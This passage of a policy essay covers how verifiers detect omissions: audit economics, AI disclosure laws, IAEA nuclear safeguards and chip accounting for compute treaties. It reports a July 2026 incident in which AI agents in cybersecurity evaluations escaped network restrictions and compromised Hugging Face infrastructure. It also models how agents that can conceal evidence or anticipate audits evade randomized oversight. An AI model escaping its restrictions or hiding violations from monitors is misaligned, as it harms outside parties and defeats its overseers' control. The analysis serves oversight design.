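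Silence becomes informative again once the verifier knows that the company has evidence it could disclose. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss gives readers this knowledge, so they can assume the worst about a listed gap if they wish. A supplier's delivery note gives an auditor the same kind of knowledge. A rule that forces companies to run a test and record that they ran it also helps because it lowers p, but the table shows that cutting p from 25% to 4% only halves the score below which companies keep quiet.

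A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing if testing itself is optional. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied sellers who choose whether to test their products. If the law makes sellers publish any result they have, and buyers trust them to obey, buyers conclude that a silent seller never tested. They don't suspect a bad result, so some sellers choose not to test. Without the law, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes to remove the suspicion. A rule that makes AI companies disclose only the risk assessments they happen to make could likewise discourage them from making any.

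### Rare audits and heavy penalties

If a verifier can't infer omissions from silence, it can threaten to punish them. In the standard account, from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a penalty deters an offence when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of getting caught, so audits could be rare if the fines were large enough.

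Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyze how this idea changes when offenders can put effort into hiding the evidence. They model AI agents that a provider oversees, but they say the mechanisms also apply to people. A company deciding whether to leave something out of a declaration faces much the same choice.

In a hypothetical example, an omission is worth $10 million to a company, and the fine is $200 million. An audit has an 80% chance of finding the omitted item, but only a 10% chance if the company spends $4 million on concealment.

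| Chance of an audit | The company's best choice | Chance that it gets caught | Expected profit from the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Omit, without concealment | 0.8% | $8.4 million |
| 2% | Omit, without concealment | 1.6% | $6.8 million |
| 5% | Omit and conceal | 0.5% | $5 million |
| 10% | Omit and conceal | 1% | $4 million |
| 20% | Omit and conceal | 2% | $2 million |
| Above 30% | Report the item | No omission to find | None |

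Raising the chance of an audit from 2% to 5% makes the verifier less likely to catch this company. But more auditing does deter other companies. One with only $3 million to gain starts reporting at 2%, because the expected fine is $3.2 million and concealment would cost more than $3 million. Stronger auditing therefore leads to fewer omissions, but those that remain are better hidden. If auditors then find fewer omissions, it may be because there are fewer to find or because they are missing more of them.

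Gans and Holden give a formula for the audit rate needed for deterrence. For each level of concealment, the formula divides the gain minus the cost of concealing by the chance that an audit would still find the evidence. The required audit rate is the largest of these results divided by the fine. In this example, the results are $12.5 million without concealment and $60 million with it, so a $200 million fine requires audits 30% of the time. A $2 billion fine would require them only 3% of the time.

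So rare audits can deter everyone if three conditions hold. The first is that some evidence survives concealment. If the company could remove every trace by spending the $4 million, it would keep a profit of $6 million regardless of the size of the fine or the frequency of audits. The verifier would then need better evidence, or a way to make omissions less profitable or concealment more expensive.

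The company also must not learn in advance whether an audit is coming. If it could find out for $2 million, it would omit the item only when no audit was coming, and this would be profitable unless audits came at least 80% of the time. The size of the fine doesn't affect this threshold, because the company would never pay it. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable, since advance warning is worth most when audits are unlikely.

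The remaining condition, that penalties can grow as large as necessary, is the hardest to meet outside the model's setting. A provider writes its AI agent's objective and can set the penalties in it, but those penalties may not change what the agent prefers. A company's assets limit what it can pay, and a state can refuse to join an agreement whose penalties it dislikes.

Gans and Holden apply the conditions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents earned nothing for stopping, and the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, so a forbidden attempt was never worse for them than giving up. Evidence of the main violation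 did survive, but the penalty was too small, and the scoring method, which the agents had reason to learn about, was fixed in advance. Credit for stopping would have reduced the temptation. A verifier could similarly ensure that a company is better off admitting to a failed safety test than hiding it.

Leniency for late confessions is harder to arrange. Suppose a company has already omitted something worth $10 million and expects to pay $4 million, on average, if it stays quiet. The fine for confessing must be below $4 million to draw out a confession but above $10 million to deter the omission in the first place, so no single fine can do both. Gans and Holden find that adding a separate, heavier penalty for carrying on after the breach can achieve both, if the verifier can make that penalty large enough and carrying on without leaving evidence is expensive.

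More monitoring also produces more suspicions to investigate. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that a regulator that invests only partly in AI monitoring can end up with congestion instead of deterrence. When there are too few people to review what the AI flags, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection.

### What current rules punish

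Laws against deception usually distinguish between lies, half-truths and silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company can break a rule against misleading investors if leaving out a fact makes its other statements misleading. Saying nothing on the subject doesn't break that rule, though it may break another rule that requires disclosure. Existing rules for AI developers differ in how much of the range from lies to silence they cover.

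| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty for false statements | Penalty for omissions | Does anyone test for omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Yes | For half-truths, missing documents and unreported incidents | The law requires no such test |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes | For half-truths and missed reports | A new state office oversees compliance, with no routine test |
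| EU code of practice and AI Act | Code voluntary; Commission can fine under the Act since August 2, 2026 | Yes, under the Act | Yes, under the Act, including incomplete answers to the Commission | The Commission can investigate, but does not have to do so routinely |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 | None | None | Auditors are to test controls, not the completeness of disclosures |

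SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. On its own, this requirement could lead to the problem Matthews and Postlewaite described, because a company with no assessment has nothing to send. The law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework for assessing such risks and penalizing them if they don't follow it.

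A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably protect a company that reported three security incidents after a sensible search and later found a fourth. This is fair to honest companies, but it gives them less reason to search beyond what seems reasonable at the time.

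SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, so readers can see many of the gaps. Omissions that developers don't disclose are harder to detect. The law requires no outside audit, and the summaries sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the company publishes. The law does protect whistleblowers, and the state must also let members of the public report safety incidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). If an AI model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could therefore report the incident even if the developer had left it out.

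New York's RAISE Act has changed since the legislature passed it. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version barred companies from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the documents the Act required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the relevant clause as a prohibition on false or misleading statements. If the final text leaves out "omissions", the change would matter less than it seems to, because a ban on misleading statements already covers half-truths, and an omission that nobody finds goes unpunished under either wording.

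New York may do more to find them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The office could use that power to ask for records it can check a company's reports against, but the Act's basic duties don't guarantee that it will.

The European Union comes closest to punishing incompleteness itself. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from an AI developer, and it can fine one that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also obtain access to a model and evaluate it. These powers would let it test for omissions, but only where it knows what to ask for. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice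 for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which carries no fines of its own. Companies that sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the risks of each of their most capable models, and in most cases to have independent outsiders evaluate those models.

The size of the fine matters a great deal. If an omission had a one in ten chance of discovery, SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation would amount to an expected fine of $100,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, the EU's maximum is $900 million, or an expected $90 million at the same odds. Damage to a company's reputation may well deter it more than California's fine does, but that also depends on discovery.

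The White House accord has no fines. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia and with Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. It asks each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

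On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord also does not ask those auditors to look for omissions. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that thoroughly for every control the company points out and never learn of a model that has no controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified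 to audit or what independence requires, and that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound, because a company that chooses both its auditor and the auditor's scope can leave something out of the audit without lying.

The rules can reinforce each other. If a large developer publicly claimed that its auditor had found no serious risks, but left out that the auditor had never seen its most capable model, California could treat the claim as misleading even though the accord has no penalty. For this reason, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to put their disclosures about computing power into their SB 53 frameworks, and later into a channel with heavier liability, such as financial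 reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check much more carefully that the figures were true. But they also warn of schemes that a company's leaders know nothing about, and a penalty for what the leaders sign can expose those schemes only if it makes the leaders look for them.

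## How nuclear inspectors test whether a declaration is complete

Most of these rules can punish an omission but don't require anyone to look for one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has looked for omissions for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons. Each of these states must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declare its nuclear material and facilities, and let inspectors check them. Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked that these declarations were correct. That year they discovered that Iraq had a second, undeclared nuclear programme, and the agency spent the following years working out how to test whether declarations were complete.

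### Balancing the books

Before 1991, an inspection was much like a stocktaking. The operator of a plant kept accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compared them with what they could count, weigh and sample. For any period, they calculated:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plutonium store starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships out 250 kg, it should end with 550 kg. If inspectors measure only 546 kg, the other 4 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or a scale may be slightly off.

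The agency aimed to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", the amount from which it could not rule out a state making a bomb. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) gives this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that bombs need) in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, in case the state had a hidden workshop ready to turn it into weapon parts. For low-enriched uranium, the goal was a year.

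Accounting alone cannot meet this goal at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty in its annual balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Suppose that 80 kg is the standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve. To limit false alarms at an honest plant to one year in twenty, inspectors can raise an alarm only when at least 132 kg is unaccounted for. A theft of 8 kg then raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reaches about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. To have the same chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg, they would need to cut the measurement error to about 0.03%.

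Specialists knew this when they planned safeguards for large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Carlson and colleagues write that these plants would handle so much plutonium that accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone opened a container even if inspectors do not weigh its contents. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

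The balance also cannot detect uranium kept entirely outside the declared plant, even with better scales. Suppose a state declares one plant and secretly mines and enriches 1,000 kg of uranium somewhere else. The secret uranium appears in none of the four terms of the equation, so the declared plant's balance is the same whether or not that uranium exists. Inspectors get a hint only if the state moves uranium between the two operations. They may find more material than the records show if it runs undeclared uranium through the declared plant, or less if it moves declared uranium to the secret plant.

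According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA recognised that a state could have a wholly undeclared programme, with no material flowing to or from inspected sites. It thought that inspectors had no means of detecting such a programme, and that governments would never accept an international police force searching their territory for one. It also expected governments with their own intelligence to pass on what they found.

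### Iraq's second programme

Iraq had this kind of programme. Inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about every six months, counted the fuel and found none missing. Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors did not visit. Iraq extracted undeclared uranium from phosphate ore in the west of the country, processed it near Mosul and built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant separated the isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it.

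After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider inspection rights there. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the electromagnetic equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

More accurate checks of the declared fuel would have revealed almost none of this. The one part they could have caught began after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when it started preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but visits were six months apart, so this might have been too late.

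### South Africa's old records

When South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, it had to declare all the highly enriched uranium it had made since 1978 without international inspection. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that this declaration was complete. In an article for the IAEA (2003), Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reform programme in the 1990s, writes that inspectors had until then tacitly assumed that a state's first declaration left nothing out.

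The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team tested whether South Africa's declaration was complete. South Africa first offered the operating records of its Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made all the country's highly enriched uranium and had since closed. The team considered these insufficient, so it asked for and obtained the accounts of both enrichment plants, the history of uranium movements in the country, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but it had kept many of these since the mid-1970s.

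Enriching uranium takes a lot of electricity, so if the pilot plant had made more enriched uranium than South Africa declared, it would probably have used more power than the declared production could explain. The team compared the electricity figures with records of when each part of the plant ran and how much uranium went in and came out. It checked random samples of the large body of data and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. The records agreed with one another and with the declared output over fifteen years.

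At South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, the team found an "apparent discrepancy" in the amount of uranium-235. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part, the tails, which together should contain as much uranium-235 as went in. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated the size of the discrepancy. The plant had produced about 371 tonnes of tails with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%, give or take 0.071 percentage points, which gives an uncertainty of about 263 kg of uranium-235 (371 tonnes × 0.071%). South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation gave its margin of error as twice that, 526 kg, and said this was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kg was missing from the account, which is about four significant quantities.

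This was a great deal of uranium, but well within the measurement error. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but paid little attention to the tails because they weren't valuable. The gap could therefore have come entirely from poor measurement, and the balance alone could not rule out a hidden stock of the same size. The team had to rely on the plant's other records, its own samples and its visits to sites. All the records came from South Africa, so their agreement was weaker evidence than an independent record would have been. But a forger would have had to invent fifteen years of power use, plant stoppages and uranium flows that matched each other and the samples. South Africa openly withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to keep its suppliers' identities secret.

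In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory of material or list of facilities was incomplete. On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who all worked in the agency's safeguards department, recalled that this complicated the mission further. According to Cochran, South Africa had built six weapons and took the last one apart in early July 1991, days before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

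The inspectors had already visited two places connected to this programme. One was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had drilled shafts up to 200 metres deep in the 1970s for nuclear explosions. Their hosts showed them a metal building there and said that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team correctly reported no evidence of nuclear tests at Vastrap, since South Africa never carried one out there. The other place was Building 5000 at the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria. South African officials described it as an abandoned facility for reactor research, but Cochran thinks it was probably where the early weapons work was done.

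Whether the declaration was incomplete depends on its scope. It had to cover the nuclear material and facilities that existed in September 1991, and by then the weapons were gone and their uranium was back with the Atomic Energy Corporation. However, it did not disclose that South Africa had once built nuclear weapons. After the announcement, the inspectors also had to establish that South Africa had kept no weapons or parts. Hooper's IAEA article describes the process as difficult, lengthy and eventually successful.

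### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea stated that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and took wipe samples from surfaces inside the reprocessing plant.

Such samples can show roughly when somebody last purified the plutonium. Purification removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays into it with a half-life of about 14.3 years. After t years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed is 1 − 2^(−t/14.3), which is about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. If North Korea had purified plutonium only once, all of its samples should have had the same age. Instead, their ages indicated that it had purified plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match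 those in the plutonium, although both were supposed to have come from the same fuel.

Careless measurement of the tails could have caused South Africa's discrepancy, but a weighing error could not explain why North Korea's plutonium, declared as a single batch, had three different ages. The inspectors could therefore be confident that North Korea had left something out, but they could not tell whether the undeclared work had produced grams of plutonium or several kilograms.

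American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold waste from reprocessing. Samples of that waste would have helped the IAEA work out how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea called the sites military and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993 the IAEA's board declared access "essential and urgent". On April 1 it found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material, and decided to report the matter to the Security Council. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that mixed up the rods, so inspectors lost their best chance of reconstructing the reactor's history from the fuel.

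According to Hooper's article, North Korea cooperated well at first, but its cooperation declined quickly once problems surfaced. As of 2003, the agency still could not conclude whether that first declaration was complete.

Both declarations raised questions that inspectors could not answer from the declarations alone. South Africa responded with more records, each of which gave inspectors another chance to find a contradiction, while North Korea restricted access. Hooper's article points out that states are not legally obliged to provide all the access to people and places that such an investigation may need. The agency may therefore depend on the goodwill of a state it has reason to doubt. If the state refuses access, the agency learns something from the refusal but still cannot locate the missing plutonium.

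### Looking at the whole country

In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can add to the comprehensive one. A state that adopts it must provide information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, as well as related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. Such access might have made a big difference at Tuwaitha, where the secret enrichment work went on close to the inspected reactors.

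The protocol also lets inspectors take environmental samples beyond declared locations. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre. Handling these materials spreads dust that is very hard to remove completely. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5% and a wipe turns up particles enriched to 80%, the state has to explain the discrepancy. The explanation may be innocent, because particles can travel on second-hand equipment. Inspectors also need to know which building to wipe, so sampling is much better at exposing undeclared work at a known site than at finding an unknown one.

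Inspectors used to judge each facility separately. To find unknown sites, the agency now has teams of analysts evaluate the state as a whole and compare its declaration with everything else the agency knows. Hooper's article lists inspection results, scientific papers, trade journals, news reports, commercial satellite images and information from other governments as sources. The analysts check whether the state's production and imports of uranium fit its declared uses, whether its equipment purchases fit its declared plants, and whether its research fits its stated plans. They also work out each plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon.

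The analysts can apply the auditor's reversed test to a whole country. Suppose a state declares one power reactor and no enrichment, but the analysts find that one of its companies has imported high-strength steel suitable for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They also find that the state's physicists have published two papers on high-speed rotors. Every entry in the declaration may be true, but these activities don't fit it. The agency can ask for an explanation and, if the protocol is in force, request a visit to the factory.

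The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. Even so, a state that makes its own equipment, publishes nothing and builds underground leaves fewer traces for inspectors to find. Other governments can sometimes fill the gap with intelligence, but they decide which secrets to share and may have their own reasons for accusing a rival. The agency therefore has to consider whether that intelligence is complete, too.

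### Whether the agency may look for undeclared material

Some states and lawyers deny that the IAEA may verify the absence of undeclared material in a country that has only the comprehensive agreement. Iran has argued this for years. Past practice gives the objectors some support, because for two decades inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites, and many people believed their authority went no further. The agreement also confines routine inspections to agreed "strategic points", a restriction that would make little sense if it were meant to authorise searches for secret plants. The objectors also argue that the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, would have been unnecessary if the older agreement already allowed the agency to search for undeclared material.

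The agency and its board interpret the same agreement differently. Under the agreement, the state accepts safeguards on "all" nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to the material a state reported, but the negotiators rejected the idea. The agreement also allows special inspections, including at places the state has not declared, when the agency cannot otherwise fulfil its responsibilities.

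The board applied this reading well before the protocol existed. It condemned Iraq in 1991 for failing to declare material. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that the previous regime had secretly reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985, and the board had this reported to the Security Council as non-compliance. The agreement refers to "peaceful" activities, but reading that word to exclude a secret weapons plant would make the agreement pointless, because a state could then avoid declaring uranium by putting it in a bomb.

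The text and the negotiating history support the agency's right to check whether a declaration is complete. The objectors have a better case that it lacks the means to do so. According to Hooper's article, the agency does what it can in countries without the protocol, but it lacks some of the information and access it would need and draws no formal conclusion about completeness there. Special inspections were supposed to help, but North Korea refused when the agency demanded one.

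### "No indication" of undeclared material

For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities.

The conclusions for 2025 came out in June 2026. Japan's nuclear regulator summarised them in 原子力規制庁's *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026).

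| Agreements in force | Number of states | The IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of undeclared material continues |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
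| Comprehensive agreement only | 1 | The same, but only for facilities unaffected by the attacks of June 2025 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 11 | No conclusion |

The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138 states with both agreements, and for about 41% of the 182 states with a comprehensive agreement. A year earlier, it reported 75 out of 137. The agency may simply have unfinished work in the 63 states still under evaluation, so they are not necessarily under suspicion. The single state in the fourth row is Iran, where inspectors could not reach the damaged sites, according to the Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*. The last 11 states still use an old version of an arrangement for states with little nuclear material, which suspends most reporting and inspection. The IAEA no longer believes it can draw any conclusion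 about them.

The broader conclusion sounds more certain than the evidence behind it. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running, and Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, correctly calls it the highest level of assurance that the IAEA provides. But the conclusion covers both declared and undeclared material, and the evidence for each is different. Inspectors can measure the declared inventory. For undeclared material, they have only a search that found nothing, and the published conclusion doesn't estimate how likely that search was to find a hidden site. That likelihood is probably much higher for a small country with one imported power plant than for a large one with its own uranium mines and an advanced engineering industry, but both can receive a conclusion with the same wording.

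The conclusion also affects how closely inspectors watch declared material. Anyone who steals used reactor fuel needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. If the agency is satisfied that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it needs to check the fuel less often. According to Hooper's article, the target time for detecting a loss of plutonium in used fuel could then rise from three months to a year. If the agency has overlooked a hidden plant, it will therefore also be slower to notice missing fuel.

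## Finding computing power that was never declared

An agreement to limit AI would raise the same worry about hidden sites as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the sites would be data centres. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised AI chips running for months. A state or company that wanted to train one in secret could misuse chips it had declared or use chips it had left off its declaration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a cheat will choose whichever option is less likely to be detected. Even flawless monitoring of every declared chip would do little to prevent cheating if nobody checked that the list was complete.

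### Why verifiers would start with chips

Developing a model also takes data, algorithms and electricity, but these are harder to account for than chips. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has so many other uses that tracking all of it would be far more intrusive. Chips are physical objects, so Harack and colleagues think verifiers can control them more easily than data or algorithms.

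Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. A verifier can therefore hope to learn the total supply of chips, which would be impossible for data or algorithms.

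Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. One of their reasons is distributed training, in which a developer splits a training run among several sites that periodically exchange results. A search for very large buildings could miss all of those sites, but a count of chips would still show that some were missing, wherever they were.

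### From the factory to the scrapyard

Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. If a company bought 8,000 chips and can show inspectors only 6,000, the inspectors can use the seller's records to discover that 2,000 are missing. This is the auditor's reversed test, with the chipmaker in place of the bank. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and compare them with the declared data centres. The proposal assumes that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

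A sales record can be accurate and still mislead a verifier about who controls the chips. In November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. A verifier who saw only the buyers' names and addresses would have counted these chips as American.

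Chips can also disappear after a genuine sale. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues for allegedly diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China in a $2.5 billion scheme. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. Dummy equipment can fool an auditor who only counts boxes, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the boxes contain working chips whose serial numbers match the sales records.

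Manufacturers could build chips that report their location. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work, describes how a chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, with the delays showing roughly where it is. A chip that stopped responding would attract attention. But a well-resourced state could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's location. Chips sold without the feature would need extra hardware to report their location.

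### A balance for one million chips

Suppose that sales records show a supply of 1,000,000 chips to a country. It declares 960,000 and reports that it has scrapped 20,000. As with plutonium, the verifier subtracts:

unaccounted remainder = 1,000,000 supplied − 960,000 declared − 20,000 scrapped = 20,000

None of these counts is exact. Suppose their standard errors are 10,000 for the supply, 2,000 for the declared chips and 5,000 for the scrapped ones. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder is √(10,000² + 2,000² + 5,000²), or about 11,400, so the 20,000 missing chips are about 1.8 standard errors from zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest country would show a remainder at least this large about one time in 25. That is suspicious, but a cautious verifier might require two standard errors before making an accusation.

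Those 20,000 chips could still be running in an undeclared data centre. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two and a half months. If the country had hidden 20,000 chips, an alarm set at two standard errors would go off only about 40% of the time. The country would have to hide about 41,000 before the verifier had a 95% chance of noticing.

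Recounting the declared chips would hardly help, because eliminating all the error in that count would lower the standard error of the remainder only from 11,400 to 11,200. Halving the error in the supply figure would lower it to about 7,300, which would put the same remainder 2.7 standard errors from zero. A verifier in this position should send inspectors to the chipmakers and distributors rather than to the declared data centres.

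The standard errors also allow only for honest mistakes. If 50,000 more chips reached the country without entering the sales records, the remainder would still be 20,000. The country could also reduce the remainder to zero by claiming to have scrapped 40,000 chips when it had scrapped only 20,000. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the destruction of old chips, or at least collect the remains and check their serial numbers.

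### Chips that are already out there

A 1% error in the supply figure is optimistic by the standards of today's public inventories. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much AI computing power exists and who owns it. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the mistake had inflated the estimated world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100), or 5%.

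Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to see how much of the world's chip stock outsiders can trace. They could match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (The total appears to be in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would differ.) They expect that researchers could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is about as large as the Oracle mistake, so a bookkeeping error could easily hide a secret data centre or be mistaken for one.

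Outsiders know much less about where the chips are. Epoch's public map of data centres covers facilities holding about 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch set out to map only the largest and most visible sites, so a government with access to permits and company records could do much better.

These inventories also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, AI chips that it makes with Google, between July and September 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Each TPU was equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so a verifier who counted only chips would underestimate what a missing shipment of the newest ones could do.

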